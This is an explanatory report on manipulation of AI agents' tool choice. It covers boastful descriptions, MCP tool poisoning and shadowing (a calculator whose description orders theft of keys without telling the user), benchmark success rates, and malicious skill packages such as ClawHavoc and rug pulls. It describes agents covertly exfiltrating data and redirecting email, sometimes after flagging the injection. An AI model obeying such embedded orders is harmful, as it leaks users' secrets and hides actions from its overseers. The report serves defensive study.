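where V is the value of a suitable meal to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V was twice the average price of the dishes. A customer who paid the average price for the right meal therefore gained as much as the meal had cost, and one who paid for the wrong meal lost the full price. The empty converter always has F = 0, so any fee the user pays for it is a pure loss.

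GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose well as buying agents when they had true information. When a perfect search gave them the three best matches, they came very close to the best possible outcome. They had to ask the sellers about prices and amenities, and the sellers in these runs had no instructions to deceive.

Bansal and colleagues also had sellers manipulate their descriptions. Some sellers invented a Michelin listing or an award nomination, some made up reviews and customer numbers, and some warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used prompt injection. The paper reports vulnerabilities across models. False credentials are especially hard to expose in this market because its agents can only search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. A buying agent that doubts a Michelin listing can ask the restaurant about it but cannot check with Michelin.

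Every model in the study tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. This bias may indirectly favour dishonest sellers, since a seller who promises everything can presumably answer sooner than one who first checks what is in stock.

### Where does marketing end?

Persuasive descriptions also have a legitimate use, since an agent can't choose a good tool if it doesn't know what the tool does. MCP's guidance recommends adding usage examples, and in Faghih's tests these made both models more likely to use the tool. "Actively maintained" is also useful information when it is true. A developer who has built a good converter and describes it plainly will lose users to a competitor who boasts, and so has an incentive to write a more persuasive description.

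The studies disagree about when persuasion becomes an attack. Faghih and colleagues describe the edits both as a practical way for developers to promote their tools and as a sign that the protocols are exploitable, without drawing a line between the two. In their experiment, they added the same praise to every tool regardless of whether the tool deserved it. Magentic Marketplace draws the line at factual truth. Its unmanipulated baseline description of a restaurant praised "bold and vibrant flavors", which counts as ordinary advertising, while an invented award counts as manipulation.

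Other studies look at who is behind the text. Anbiaee's group counts a word-for-word copy of an honest tool description as an attack, even if it is also true of the copycat tool, because a request meant for one provider goes to another. Zhao and colleagues group promotional and deceptive descriptions together because a malicious server is behind both in their scenario. *MCPXKIT* similarly treats phrases such as "best practice" and "recommended tool" as manipulation when they lead the agent to a malicious tool.

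Truth is the most useful of these criteria for someone who just wants a PDF converted, but nobody can judge it by reading the description. A filter that removed superlatives would delete "the most accurate PDF converter available" whether or not the converter worked, and it would leave "99.8% accuracy", which sounds like a measurement. Neutral wording would make competition fairer among honest sellers, but it would not expose dishonest ones.

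If every seller boasted, the advantage would largely disappear. In Faghih's tests, a tool with the two assertive sentences easily beat a plain one, but it came out roughly even, at 36.8% to 38.3%, against a rival that combined those sentences with other claims. The honest converter's seller can therefore win back its share by boasting too. The agent would then again have two similar descriptions and could not tell from them which converter works.

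### What the agent would need to know

How much a claim should count depends on who would make it. In the notation of probability, where the odds that a tool works are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't:

> odds(works | claim) = odds(works) × P(claim | works) / P(claim | does not work)

If makers of empty converters claim 99.8% accuracy as readily as makers of working ones, the agent learns nothing from the claim. If they claim it more readily, the claim counts against the tool. Suppose that 1 in 25 converters is empty, which is close to the share of overclaims that Shi's group found among audited tools, and that makers of empty converters are four times as likely to boast. The chance that a converter works then falls from 96% to 86% once its maker boasts. The factor of four is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how readily the two kinds of seller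 boast. But a model that strongly favours boastful tools is acting as if makers of working tools were much more likely to boast, and it has no grounds for assuming this when anyone can write the claim.

To choose correctly, the agent needs evidence that is harder to produce for an empty converter than for a working one. Faghih and colleagues propose records of a tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents and combined by a trusted third party or a decentralised procedure. These records would themselves need protection against forgery. Tasks with known answers can also provide evidence. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* describes AgentNet, a system of cooperating agents that solve such tasks during a training phase and learn from the results which agents are good at which tasks.

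An agent could tell the two converters apart by giving each a one-page PDF whose text it already has. The honest converter would return that text and the empty one would return filler, regardless of their descriptions. The leaking converter would also pass this test, as would an impostor's working copy of the honest converter. To rule those out, the agent would need to know where the file goes and who runs the server.

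## How can a tool's description give the agent orders?

A tool that converts PDFs into text can work reliably and still have a description in which its maker has added instructions for the agent, such as to email a copy of the user's contract to an outsider. The model reads these instructions along with the user's request and may carry out both. In tests of 18 models in July 2026, such instructions worked about half the time against the weakest model and almost never against the strongest.

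This attack doesn't require a false claim. If the agent sends the contract with the user's own mail tool, the converter has sent nothing and has done what its maker advertised.

### A calculator that collects keys

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". Its main example is a calculator that takes two numbers and an unexpected third input, a side note. The tool's description first explains that it adds the two numbers. It then gives the model instructions, marked as important, to copy two private files into the side note and not tell the user. The description claims that the tool will not work unless the files are copied.

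Invariant Labs tried this on Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. The two files were Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes passwords for them, and a private key for logging in to other computers. The agent opened both with its own ability to read files, which it needs for ordinary programming work, and then called the calculator with the two numbers and the contents of the files. That call delivered the secrets to the attacker, because a server receives every input the agent fills in.

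The server then added the numbers and returned the correct sum. The hidden passage also included an instruction to explain in detail how addition works, to keep the user occupied. Cursor showed a dialog for the user to approve the call, but it displayed little more than the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the key.

The calculator's code is a single line that adds two numbers, so reading it would not have helped much. The only oddity is an input that the code never uses.

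### Orders from a tool that nobody calls

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted one offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered the calculator, whose description now included a passage about the email tool. According to this passage, all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It never mentioned the change, so the wrong address appeared only in the tool call's inputs.

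The user in this experiment didn't need to add any numbers. The calculator could influence the agent without running because the client loads the descriptions of all connected tools into the same context, and the model processes all of them when it generates its next action. MCP doesn't limit a description's influence to its own tool. Guo and colleagues describe this lack of isolation as a basic weakness of the protocol, since it lets one server influence how the agent uses another's tools. Security researchers call this interference *shadowing*.

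Installing the instructing converter therefore puts a user at risk for as long as its server stays connected, even if they never convert a PDF. The attack is also hard to find afterwards, because a log of the agent's calls would list only the trusted email tool. Limits on what a new tool may do don't help either, because the agent does the damage with a tool the user has already permitted.

### Why does the model obey?

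Tool descriptions reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's request, so they share the weakness behind all prompt injection. In a 30 June warning about poisoned tools, Microsoft (2026) points out that an agent cannot distinguish its owner's instructions from those a tool's maintainer has slipped in.

Ignoring all instructions in descriptions would not work, because honest descriptions contain them too. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a simple scanner for suspicious instructions on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It raised nine false alarms, six of them because the description referred the model to a neighbouring tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". This advice is useful but has the same form as the sentence that redirected the email.

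Models don't follow every order they come across, though. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took malicious commands that an older test had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched on, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for orders written specially for descriptions. One explanation is that the older commands gave the model no occasion or reason to act, while the new ones looked like a step in the user's task. The group also suspects that a model pays more attention to a tool's result because it is the latest text in the context. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them by looking inside the models.

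### What do people see?

People could often recognise such an order if they read it, but most applications show them only a short summary of the tool. Microsoft gives the example of a finance team whose agent answers questions about suppliers. The agent can access the company's supplier records and email, as well as an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner has approved that server, but nobody has done a separate security review.

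A developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the full description now includes an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check, supposedly to detect fraud. If the company's settings don't require a new approval, the change takes effect at once. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends them with the bank details. The server returns a believable answer and passes the invoices to the attacker.

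Every step in this chain is one that the agent has permission to take, so the default settings may raise no alarm. Microsoft presents the story as a pattern and names no victim, although it reports seeing the underlying techniques used against business agents in 2026. (A later section covers cases found in use.)

The material that tools fetch can also contain text that models see and people don't. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. Programmers submit changes with a description, which can contain comments that the web page doesn't display. The server passed these hidden comments to the agent along with the rest of the description. In a demonstration by the security firm Manifold, a hidden comment caused an agent reviewing a change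 to read a confidential page in another project and post it where the attacker could see it. The demonstration worked only because the agent could run tools without asking and its user had wider access than the attacker.

### The first large tests

*MCPTox* was the first systematic test of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues chose 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and added one poisoned tool at a time to the list that the model saw. They used 1,348 attacks according to the paper's abstract, though its table of attack types adds up to 1,497. They counted an attack as successful if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools in a way that would carry out the malicious order. If the model called the poisoned tool instead, they counted the attack as a failure, because such a call is easier to notice.

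Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, changed one input of a call the user wanted anyway, as in the email example. Explicit refusals were very rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just carried on with the user's request.

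Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this, since turning it on raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. The evidence on model size is weaker because the rate did not rise consistently with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% for the one with 14 billion, 58.5% for the one with 32 billion and 50.6% for the largest.

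People had written or edited all these attacks. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to improve the poisoned descriptions. They tested them on 548 of the *MCPTox* cases, in which the description of a tool the agent never calls makes it misuse another tool. The success rate rose from 44.8% to 78.4% against DeepSeek-V3, but barely changed against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, an AI detector flagged only 0.3% of the improved descriptions as malicious.

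The paper's headline result, a rise from 48.2% to 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, is less reliable. In *MCPTox*, the original versions of these cases succeeded against the same model at most 6.8% of the time. The two papers' starting figures roughly agree for most of the other models, so something about the GPT-3.5-turbo runs must have differed.

### How do the models of 2026 compare?

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the broadest recent test on 22–24 July 2026. They gave each agent a legitimate server with tools for handling files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. Another server stood in for the attacker's and recorded the data it received. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, each through eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and once through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Most attacks used tool descriptions,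 while others used input formats, labels or tool results.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs. The table shows the rates for eleven of the models.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 14.5% |
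| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 44.1% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 49.7% |

These rates depend on what counts as a success. Shaikh and Montaruli counted a run if the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, read a planted file it had no reason to read, or contacted the attacker's server. They could confirm that the secret had arrived in only 255 of the 2,113 successful runs (12.1%). That share understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the others the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools only recorded the call in the experiment, but a real attacker would have received the call. But in 290 of the successful runs, the agent read a file and nothing left the computer afterward.

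A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. DeepSeek-R1 had a very low rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, but the attacks in *MCPTox* succeeded against it 70.9% of the time. The two tests used different attacks and may have used different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well the models did their tasks without poisoning, so a model that is bad at using tools could look safe. Poor tool use is a less likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.8's result, because it explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 valid runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason.

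Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out only ten attacks, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection before sending the data. So an agent may have followed an injected order even if its answer warns about it.

### Orders that look like part of the job

Newer models do worse when the order resembles a normal step of the task. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this on WebMCP, a new protocol through which websites offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. The attacker controlled a third-party script on the website, such as an advertising component, and used it to add a tool to the website's list of tools. The tool's description presented it as a required step before a legitimate one, such as sending an email. The agents had four tasks, including writing a sales report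 and completing an online purchase.

An attack counted as successful if the agent called the added tool, which immediately passed the task's data to the attacker. This happened in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents still completed 81% of the users' tasks, so most users would have had no reason to suspect anything. When the attacker instead replaced a legitimate tool before the session began, the attack succeeded in every run with all three models, but the agents completed only 17% of the tasks.

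The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is far above the 1.5% for Opus 4.8 in the July test. The newer version may be better, but the orders were also different. In many of the July attacks, the order was to send a file of secrets to an unknown address, which a model can learn to distrust. An extra step before sending a report looks harmless and is common in real workflows. If this explains the difference, a model that rarely falls for attempts to steal passwords might still send a contract through an additional "compliance check".

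Lee and colleagues also found that a single label could be enough to get a model to call the added tool. With neutral text and no label, no model called it. After the attacker marked it as read-only, GPT-5.4 called it in 60% of runs and the other two models in all of them. The models seem to have taken the label as a sign of safety, though MCP's maintainers regard it as only a hint. The exact rates may not carry over to other situations. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the description in every run in this part of the study, but in 38% of runs in the main test.

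The poisoned description also worked more often when it appeared early. It worked in 82% of runs if it appeared before the agent had handled any sensitive data, but in only 28% if it appeared just before the last step. Clients usually load an ordinary MCP server's descriptions at the start, which favours the attacker.

### What training achieves

Training is the most plausible reason for the large differences between models. Anthropic's three newer models in the July test all stayed below 2%, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But newer models are not always safer, since attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a developer's investment in this kind of training matters more than a model's size or age, although they could not observe the training.

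Their attacks came from published research, so some models may have learned to recognise those particular attacks rather than the general danger. Attacks that adapt to their target do better than fixed ones, about twice as well in one study they cite.

Even a low success rate is a risk when many people use the same tool. If a poisoned converter were connected to 1,000 agents and succeeded against 1.5% of them, about 15 users would lose data. The attacker can also beat the average by choosing the most effective wording. In the July test, orders in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time across the models, while orders hidden in invisible characters never succeeded.

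### What filters catch

A filter can check descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that looks for typical command phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the harmless descriptions. The search for command phrases accounted for every detection. The attacks it missed included orders phrased as company policy, orders in other languages and orders placed outside the description, for instance in a tool's results. Filters that use a language model can judge meaning as well as wording, but the *MCP-ITP* experiments with an AI detector show that attackers can evade those too.

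Another method, *spotlighting*, puts markers around outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Its protection depends on developers applying it everywhere. Microsoft's Azure DevOps server already used it for wiki pages and build logs, but not for the descriptions of code changes. Manifold exploited that gap, which was still open on 21 July 2026, according to The Hacker News. Spotlighting is also awkward for tool descriptions, because the model has to follow their legitimate instructions to use the tool. Designs that separate instructions from data more strictly, explained in a later section, restrict what the agent can do even when the model follows a malicious instruction.

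The frameworks add little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the eleven frameworks checks the content of tool descriptions. Attacks had almost the same overall success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%, in nine of the twelve set-ups, including the one without a framework. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, but only because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which some attacks relied on. The rate was highest for smolagents, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, which may bypass training that used the more common format.

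The two researchers reported these and related weaknesses to four organisations, but none accepted responsibility for fixing them. The maintainers of MCP's programming kit said responsibility lay with the host application, which is supposed to review tool calls. LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that it was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a server a company runs itself, but it doesn't help someone who has found a converter in a public registry.

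Microsoft recommends that companies using such servers treat a tool's description like the agent's own basic instructions, review every change to it, and have a person approve actions with serious consequences, such as sharing files outside the company. Approval works only if the person can see the call's full inputs, which the dialog in the calculator experiment didn't show. Even then, a person reviewing a redirected email would have to notice that one address is wrong.

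## What malicious tools and skills have been found in use?

Security researchers have found hundreds of malicious skill packages in public registries, and one company has counted thousands. Some trick users into installing malware by presenting it as a requirement. Others hide what they do or stay harmless until enough people have installed them. A few publishers account for most of the packages in the best-documented counts. The number of people harmed is unknown.

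The evidence covers skill packages much better than MCP servers. A skill package usually runs on the user's computer with all the user's permissions, so an attacker who gets one installed doesn't have to break into anything.

### The false prerequisite

In early 2026 many people began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Its users find skill packages on ClawHub. The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. At the start of February, the security firm Koi reported that it had audited all 2,857 packages on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

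These packages had names such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro, and their documentation looked professional. The "Prerequisites" section listed something else to install first. On Windows, this was a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into Terminal, the app for typing commands. The command fetched a script, which downloaded and ran the malware.

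Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

These packages made false claims about their prerequisites, which are hard to recognise because legitimate tools have prerequisites too. A PDF converter, for example, may need a separate program to read scanned pages. The trick also doesn't depend on a weakness in the model, since users can carry out the steps themselves. By mid-February, Koi had found fakes in about 25 more categories, including PDF tools and scanners that supposedly check other skills for malware.

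An agent can also lead its user to malware. The security firm Island describes an operation called FakeGit, whose operators copy software projects and add malicious ZIP files. An agent searching for a new skill or MCP server can find such a project, mistake its instructions for genuine documentation and pass them on to the user. The operation's fake AI tools appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Island also reports 14 million downloads across the whole operation, not just for the AI tools.

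The six ClawHub packages outside the main campaign used other methods. Like the leaking converter, two of them, including better-polymarket, had working code for their advertised job, which was searching a prediction market. About 180 lines into that code, one line that ran during ordinary searches opened a connection that let the attacker type commands on the user's machine. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, found that this connection could stay open after the agent finished its task.

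### Packages that conceal what they do

The most careful count, in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 157 malicious packages among 98,380 collected in January 2026 from two registries that index public code on GitHub. The researchers used fixed rules and a language model to search the packages for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment that contained fake keys as bait, and recorded which files it opened and which servers it contacted. Something suspicious happened in 762 cases, and two of the researchers examined each by hand to identify the 157 malicious packages.

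One of the 157 is a package for sending email. It instructs the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in the conversation. Another forbids the agent to use its function for asking the user questions. These packages work like the instructing converter.

Such orders are less common than the paper's title suggests. Only 24 of the 157 packages tried to override the user's or the system's instructions. Undocumented functions were much more common. In 115 packages (73%), Liu and colleagues found at least one function that users could not have inferred from the public description, most often a connection to an undisclosed server. For example, one package was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for PowerPoint files. Its author had added three lines to almost 500 lines of instructions, telling the agent to run a "backup"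 script that uploaded the user's file to an outside server.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 packages, or 54.1%, using the same template to present each as an integration with a different brand. The template included an assurance that users' credentials are never transmitted, but its installation instructions downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. The leaking converter's description contains a similar assurance.

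### Tools that turn harmful later

The first widely reported rug pull involved an MCP server, the npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had no connection to Postmark. Early versions worked as expected, but in September 2025 a new version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The messages still reached their recipients, who could not see the extra address.

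A much larger case followed in the summer of 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that attackers published lookalikes of skills for two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The Paperclip lookalikes were clean while they built up installs on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. On 11 July the attackers added malicious content. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the altered skills contained instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them to the attackers' servers.

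By 2 August this family of packages had more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims may be lower, because the registry counts every install, including repeat installs by the same person. Some installs also date from before 11 July, and a user whose copy never updated may not have received the malicious version.

In a press release about the same research, Zenity (2026) reports that another malicious skill went undetected for several months, gained over 250,000 installs and became one of the 150 most popular skills in a registry. The researchers also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved and left empty, apparently for later attacks.

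In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated that an attacker doesn't have to change the package (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage and described it as a way to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

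The package contained instructions for the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link to a site that AIR owned. At first the link led to the real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the package safe. Once enough people had installed the package, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only emailed the user's address to AIR.

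AIR counted about 26,000 agents in this way, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed this figure, and AIR had a reason to prefer a large number because it was launching a marketplace for skills at the time. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the figure, but Sequoia has invested in AIR and provides no independent evidence.

In September 2026, Hoppe examined the package and the traces of its submission on GitHub for *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026). The file was still online, and he found no malicious line in it. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever was missing and not bother the user with technicalities. Hoppe points out that an honest developer might write the same instructions for a new product. The only false element was the address, which contained the product's name but did not belong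 to Google. His findings explain how the attack worked, but the number of agents that ran the script can't be determined from the file.

These cases need different precautions. Users who stayed on an early version of postmark-mcp never ran the added line, but staying on an early version of AIR's package would not have helped, because the change took place on a website. Harmless packages also rely on outside content that can change, so this is weak evidence that a package is malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report by the security firm Snyk, describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly downloads new versions of its own instructions. Whoever operates Moltbook could therefore give orders to all the agents that use the skill. The report puts Moltbook's user base at 1.5 million.

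### How common are malicious packages?

Published rates of malicious packages range from about one in six to about one in 600. The security firm Bitdefender reported the highest rate, finding malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Another security firm, ESET, found a much lower rate in its count of some 900,000 packages, which Expert Insights reported in *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

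| Count | Where and when | Malicious packages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 of over 10,700 | 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, 3 February 2026 | 76 of 3,984, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | First half of 2026 | Over 3,000 of about 900,000 | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two other registries, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380, confirmed by running them | 0.16% |

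Koi's figure of 12% malicious packages is fair for ClawHub during a mass upload, but not for skill packages in general. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, six malicious packages remain among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found elsewhere. Removing the most prolific actor from their data lowers that rate to 0.07%. The share therefore depends mainly on whether a mass uploader is active in a registry when somebody counts.

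Liu and colleagues stress that the 0.16% is a minimum. Their test ran for only a minute at a time, and some malware waits for a certain date or kind of machine. They re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. In 93.2% of these they found code whose trigger had not occurred during the test, and another 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. If all such code were malicious, the rate for the whole collection would be about 4%. But the researchers never saw the dormant code act, and they call it a potential threat, so the 4% is much less certain than the 0.16%.

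Snyk's scanner raised at least one critical warning for 534 packages on ClawHub, or 13.4%. A warning is only a reason to look more closely, so this figure doesn't confirm Koi's 12%. Snyk's staff confirmed 76 packages as malicious, or 1.9%, but this is also a minimum because they didn't have time to review everything the scanner had flagged.

The headline of Snyk's announcement (Snyk, 2026) cites "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the underlying report, however, 1,467 is the number of packages with any security issue, including ones as ordinary as careless password handling. The report found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's packages.

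Even counts of the same campaign differ. OpenSourceMalware, a project that tracks malicious software packages, recorded 28 uploads between 27 and 29 January and 386 more by 2 February. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a total of 1,184 by 5 February, from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. That total would be about 30% of all the packages Snyk had counted on ClawHub two days earlier. Perhaps it includes several versions of the same package, which Snyk counted only once.

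All of these rates except Bitdefender's and Koi's are well below the rate of mismatches between description and code, which Shi's group put at about one in ten MCP tools. The counts cover different software, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the gap suggests that most false descriptions come from carelessness or optimism rather than attackers.

### Who was harmed?

Very little is known about victims. Koi's report lists what Atomic Stealer can take, but not what it took from anyone. Zenity Labs could not establish how many people its 1.7 million installs represent, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, although the headline refers to a growing number of victims. Liu and colleagues watched packages send off the fake keys, which shows that the theft works but not that it happened to a real user.

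Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a live variant with nearly 100 installations, one of the few modest figures. Not all of these installations led to infection, because a false prerequisite delivers the malware only if the user or the agent also follows the extra instructions.

Some harm would be hard for victims to notice. Unit 42 describes a ClawHub package called money-radar, which offered to compare banks, brokers and other financial services. The package told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any question, and to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. A user who opened an account on this advice may have chosen a worse bank, a harm that a malware scanner would not detect.

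A second package, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet to launch a new token together. The operator bought the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The operator could later sell it at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a fraudulent scheme but gives no figure for the losses.

### What did the registries do?

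As ClawHub's first response, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting skills, and the site automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This is fast, but it also lets four accounts hide a competitor's legitimate skill. On 5 February, eight of the 76 packages that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available.

ClawHub then began to screen packages with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious packages that the site had not blocked. Two of them, published in May as assistants for stock-market traders, used almost the same false prerequisite as the first campaign. ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Another package carried 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. After Unit 42's report, OpenClaw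 deleted all five packages and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen packages.

Vercel and GitHub also acted quickly, taking down the packages within 12 hours of Zenity reporting them. The two registries in the study by Liu and colleagues eventually removed all 157 packages that the study had classified as malicious. The researchers treat these removals as independent confirmation of their classifications, but the confirmation is weak because a registry has little to lose by deleting an obscure package that university researchers call malicious.

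Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete the copies on users' computers, so people who had installed one of the skills in Zenity's report had to find and remove it themselves. Copies can also remain in other collections of skills, and new users may install them from there.

### Which cases are missing?

A few actors may account for a large share of the known cases partly because mass-produced attacks are the easiest to find. Once Koi had recognised the ClawHavoc prerequisite, it could search for the same text in every other package. A one-off such as better-polymarket is harder to find this way because few or no other packages resemble it.

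These counts would not include the empty converter. A tool that returns filler steals nothing, so security firms have no reason to list it as malware, even if a user relied on the wrong contract. The counts also omit remote MCP servers, because outsiders can't inspect them.

Most of those who found these malicious tools and skills also sell protection against them. Koi's report ends by promoting its scanner, and Zenity announced its discoveries together with a new testing service. The packages existed, and registries removed them, but selling protection gives a firm a reason to put its largest number in the headline, as Snyk did.

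Academic work can also blur the line between demonstrations and real attacks. Liu and colleagues cite a case of ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, among real-world incidents that they say confirm exploitation at scale, but they describe it in their reference list as a demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks.

A more reliable rate would require experts to examine a random sample of packages, including those no scanner had flagged. Liu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they needed 150 harmless packages for a test. They drew packages at random from the unflagged ones, and two researchers read and ran the code of each. They replaced 12 packages because the two researchers could not agree on whether those packages were harmless.

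## What can be found by inspecting a tool before use?

Inspection means reading a tool's description, and its code if available, without running anything. It catches many descriptions that contain orders to the agent. Reading the code also exposes many false claims, but without it, a modest, well-written false claim looks the same as a true one. Even a good checker raises mostly false alarms when bad tools are rare.

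Inspection can be as simple as a format check, which confirms that the required fields are present. A more thorough check uses fixed rules to search the text or code for suspicious words, characters and commands. A language model can also act as a *judge*, reading the material and assessing what it means.

### How SECCARD checks an Agent Card

SECCARD, a program by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, applies all of these methods to Agent Cards, the files in which A2A agents advertise themselves. It looks for ten kinds of attack in three groups:

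- **Manipulating the choice.** The card contains orders to the agent that reads it, unsupported boasts, or a request that security checkers return a favourable verdict.
- **Misrepresenting capabilities.** The card exaggerates its skills, lists skills that don't fit its purpose (a weather assistant that trades cryptocurrency), or combines harmless-looking skills that are dangerous together.
- **Evading detection.** The card uses lookalike characters, masses of irrelevant text, deceptive web addresses or missing fields to get past a checker.

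The program first checks that the card has the eight mandatory fields. It then applies fixed rules that give points for each of seven groups of warning signs. A card with three to seven points counts as suspicious, and one with eight or more as malicious. These rules are crude, but they always give the same card the same result, and no instruction in the card can change it.

Finally, a language model reads the card's free text, which the program places between markers that identify it as untrusted. The model has no tools or memory, so an instruction that hijacks it can do little more than change its verdict. It reads only the first 6 kilobytes, which is enough for more than 95% of the real cards the group collected. An attacker could put an instruction after that point, but the fixed rules check the whole card and treat unusual length as a warning sign.

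The methods gave different results for a real card from emc2ai.io. The card advertises an agent called Einstein, with a claimed accuracy of 94.7%, and includes the statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. It passed the format check. The fixed rules rated it suspicious because it combined a superlative with an unsupported figure. The language models rated it malicious because the text is an attempt to dictate which agent to recommend.

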